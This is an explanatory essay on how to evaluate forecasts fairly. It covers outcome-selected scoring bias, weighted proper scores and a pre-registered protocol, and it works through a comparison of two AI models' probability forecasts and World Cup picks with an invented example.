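People tend to judge forecasters after a financial crash, an earthquake or a shock election. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this favours alarmists. They simulated 10,000 values of an uncertain quantity. One forecaster knew the true mean in each case and reported it, while an "extremist" always added 2.5. Over all the cases, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the honest forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the honest forecaster.

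Scoring only the events that happened also distorts comparisons of probability forecasts. Suppose 100 disasters each have a 5% chance and five happen. On those five, a forecaster that always said 60% has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), while one that correctly said 5% scores 0.90. Over all 100, the first scores 0.35 and the second 0.05. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating the cases by outcome biases the evaluation even if none are discarded.

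The same error appears in reports about draws. 凤凰网科技 calls draws a clear weakness of the 12 AI systems, which got only about three of 108 picks right in nine drawn matches. Any forecaster that picks the most likely result will do badly on matches selected because they were drawn. A fair check would select matches by forecast instead, for example by taking every match in which a model gave a draw at least a 30% chance and counting how many were drawn.

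Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the usual evaluation of point forecasts so that it emphasises extreme events fairly. With full distributions, an evaluator can use a weighted proper score, such as a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to high thresholds. This score is applied to every case, including those where no extreme event occurred, so false alarms still worsen the forecaster's score.

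### A protocol

An evaluator can avoid most of these faults by taking the decisions in the right order:

1. Choose future questions by a stated rule, such as every national election in a given quarter. Write the resolution rule for each and note which questions belong to the same event.
2. Choose the main score, the baselines, the treatment of missing answers and the statistical test. Estimate from earlier data the smallest difference that the comparison could reliably detect, and add events if it is too large.
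3. Fix the prompt, model versions, settings, information and number of runs. Test the prompt on practice questions that will not count.
4. Publish the plan with a date, before collecting any forecasts.
5. Collect all the forecasts and baseline probabilities within a short period, and save every reply in full.
6. Resolve the questions without looking at the forecasts.
7. Score every question, calculate the paired differences and group them by event.
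8. Publish every forecast, outcome and failed reply, along with any departure from the plan.

If publishing the forecasts early might influence the events or other entrants, the evaluator can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the forecast file. Once the file is released, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

### An example with 60 questions

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 12 events, such as elections, central-bank meetings and court rulings, with five yes/no questions about each. The models and all the figures are invented. Neither model has web search, and both receive the same one-page summary of each event. Each model answers each question five times in new conversations, and the evaluator scores the average of the five probabilities. The prompt is:

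> Today is 1 March 2027. Using the summary below, estimate the probability that the answer to the question is "yes" under the resolution rule given. You may reason first. End with one number from 0 to 100, to one decimal place. Give a number even if you are very unsure.

One of the questions is "Will the governing party win at least 60 of the 120 seats?" Under its rule, the electoral commission's certified result decides the answer, and the answer is "no" if the vote has not taken place by 30 June.

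After all 60 questions have resolved, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Picks that were right | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Average probability given to the pick | 78% | 82% | 76% |

For each event, the evaluator averages B's score minus A's over the five questions. The 12 averages are 0.07, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and −0.03. Their mean is 0.015 in A's favour and their standard deviation is 0.033, so the standard error is 0.033/√12, or about 0.0096. With only 12 values, a 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from −0.006 to 0.036.

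If the evaluator treated the 60 questions as independent and the individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.049, that interval would instead run from 0.002 to 0.028, which excludes zero. The evaluator would report a significant win for A, but the apparent precision would come from counting each event five times.

The data justify this sentence:

> On 60 questions about 12 events, model A's average Brier score was 0.015 better than model B's (95% interval: 0.006 worse to 0.036 better), so the comparison does not show which model forecasts better.

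These results do not justify calling the models equal either, since A could be ahead by as much as 0.036. If the true difference is 0.015, we would need about 40 events, or 200 questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The calibration figures are just as uncertain. B's picks had an average probability of 82% and were right 72% of the time. The gap suggests overconfidence, but the 72% would have a standard error of about 6 points even if all the questions were independent, and the shared events make that error larger. The evaluator can say B was more confident than A on these questions, but not that B was miscalibrated.

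### When only point forecasts exist

If the evaluator had kept only the picks, the result would be little more than A's 44 correct answers and B's 43. Suppose the models disagreed on five questions, of which A got three right and B two. The exact McNemar test then gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible.

*Using AI to predict the outcome of World Cup games* (Belshaw, 2026) discusses a website that compared AI models' picks with FIFA rankings and one person's picks. In the group stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 47 of 72 results right and Claude Fable 5 got 46. Belshaw doubted that the differences were significant, and the AI assistant he asked agreed. A one-match lead cannot be significant in this test, however many matches the models disagreed on. The 95% Wilson interval for 47 out of 72 runs from 54% to 75%.

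A report based only on the models' chosen answers should give the number of correct answers, the number of possible answers to each question, the baseline's result on the same questions, how often the models disagreed, and which model was right when they did. For questions about quantities, it should name the error measure and the summary the prompt asked for, such as the median. It should not describe a model as calibrated, overconfident or cautious.

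By this standard, the Tom's Guide test of 9 June shows only that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, in unspecified versions, named Spain in the one published reply from each.
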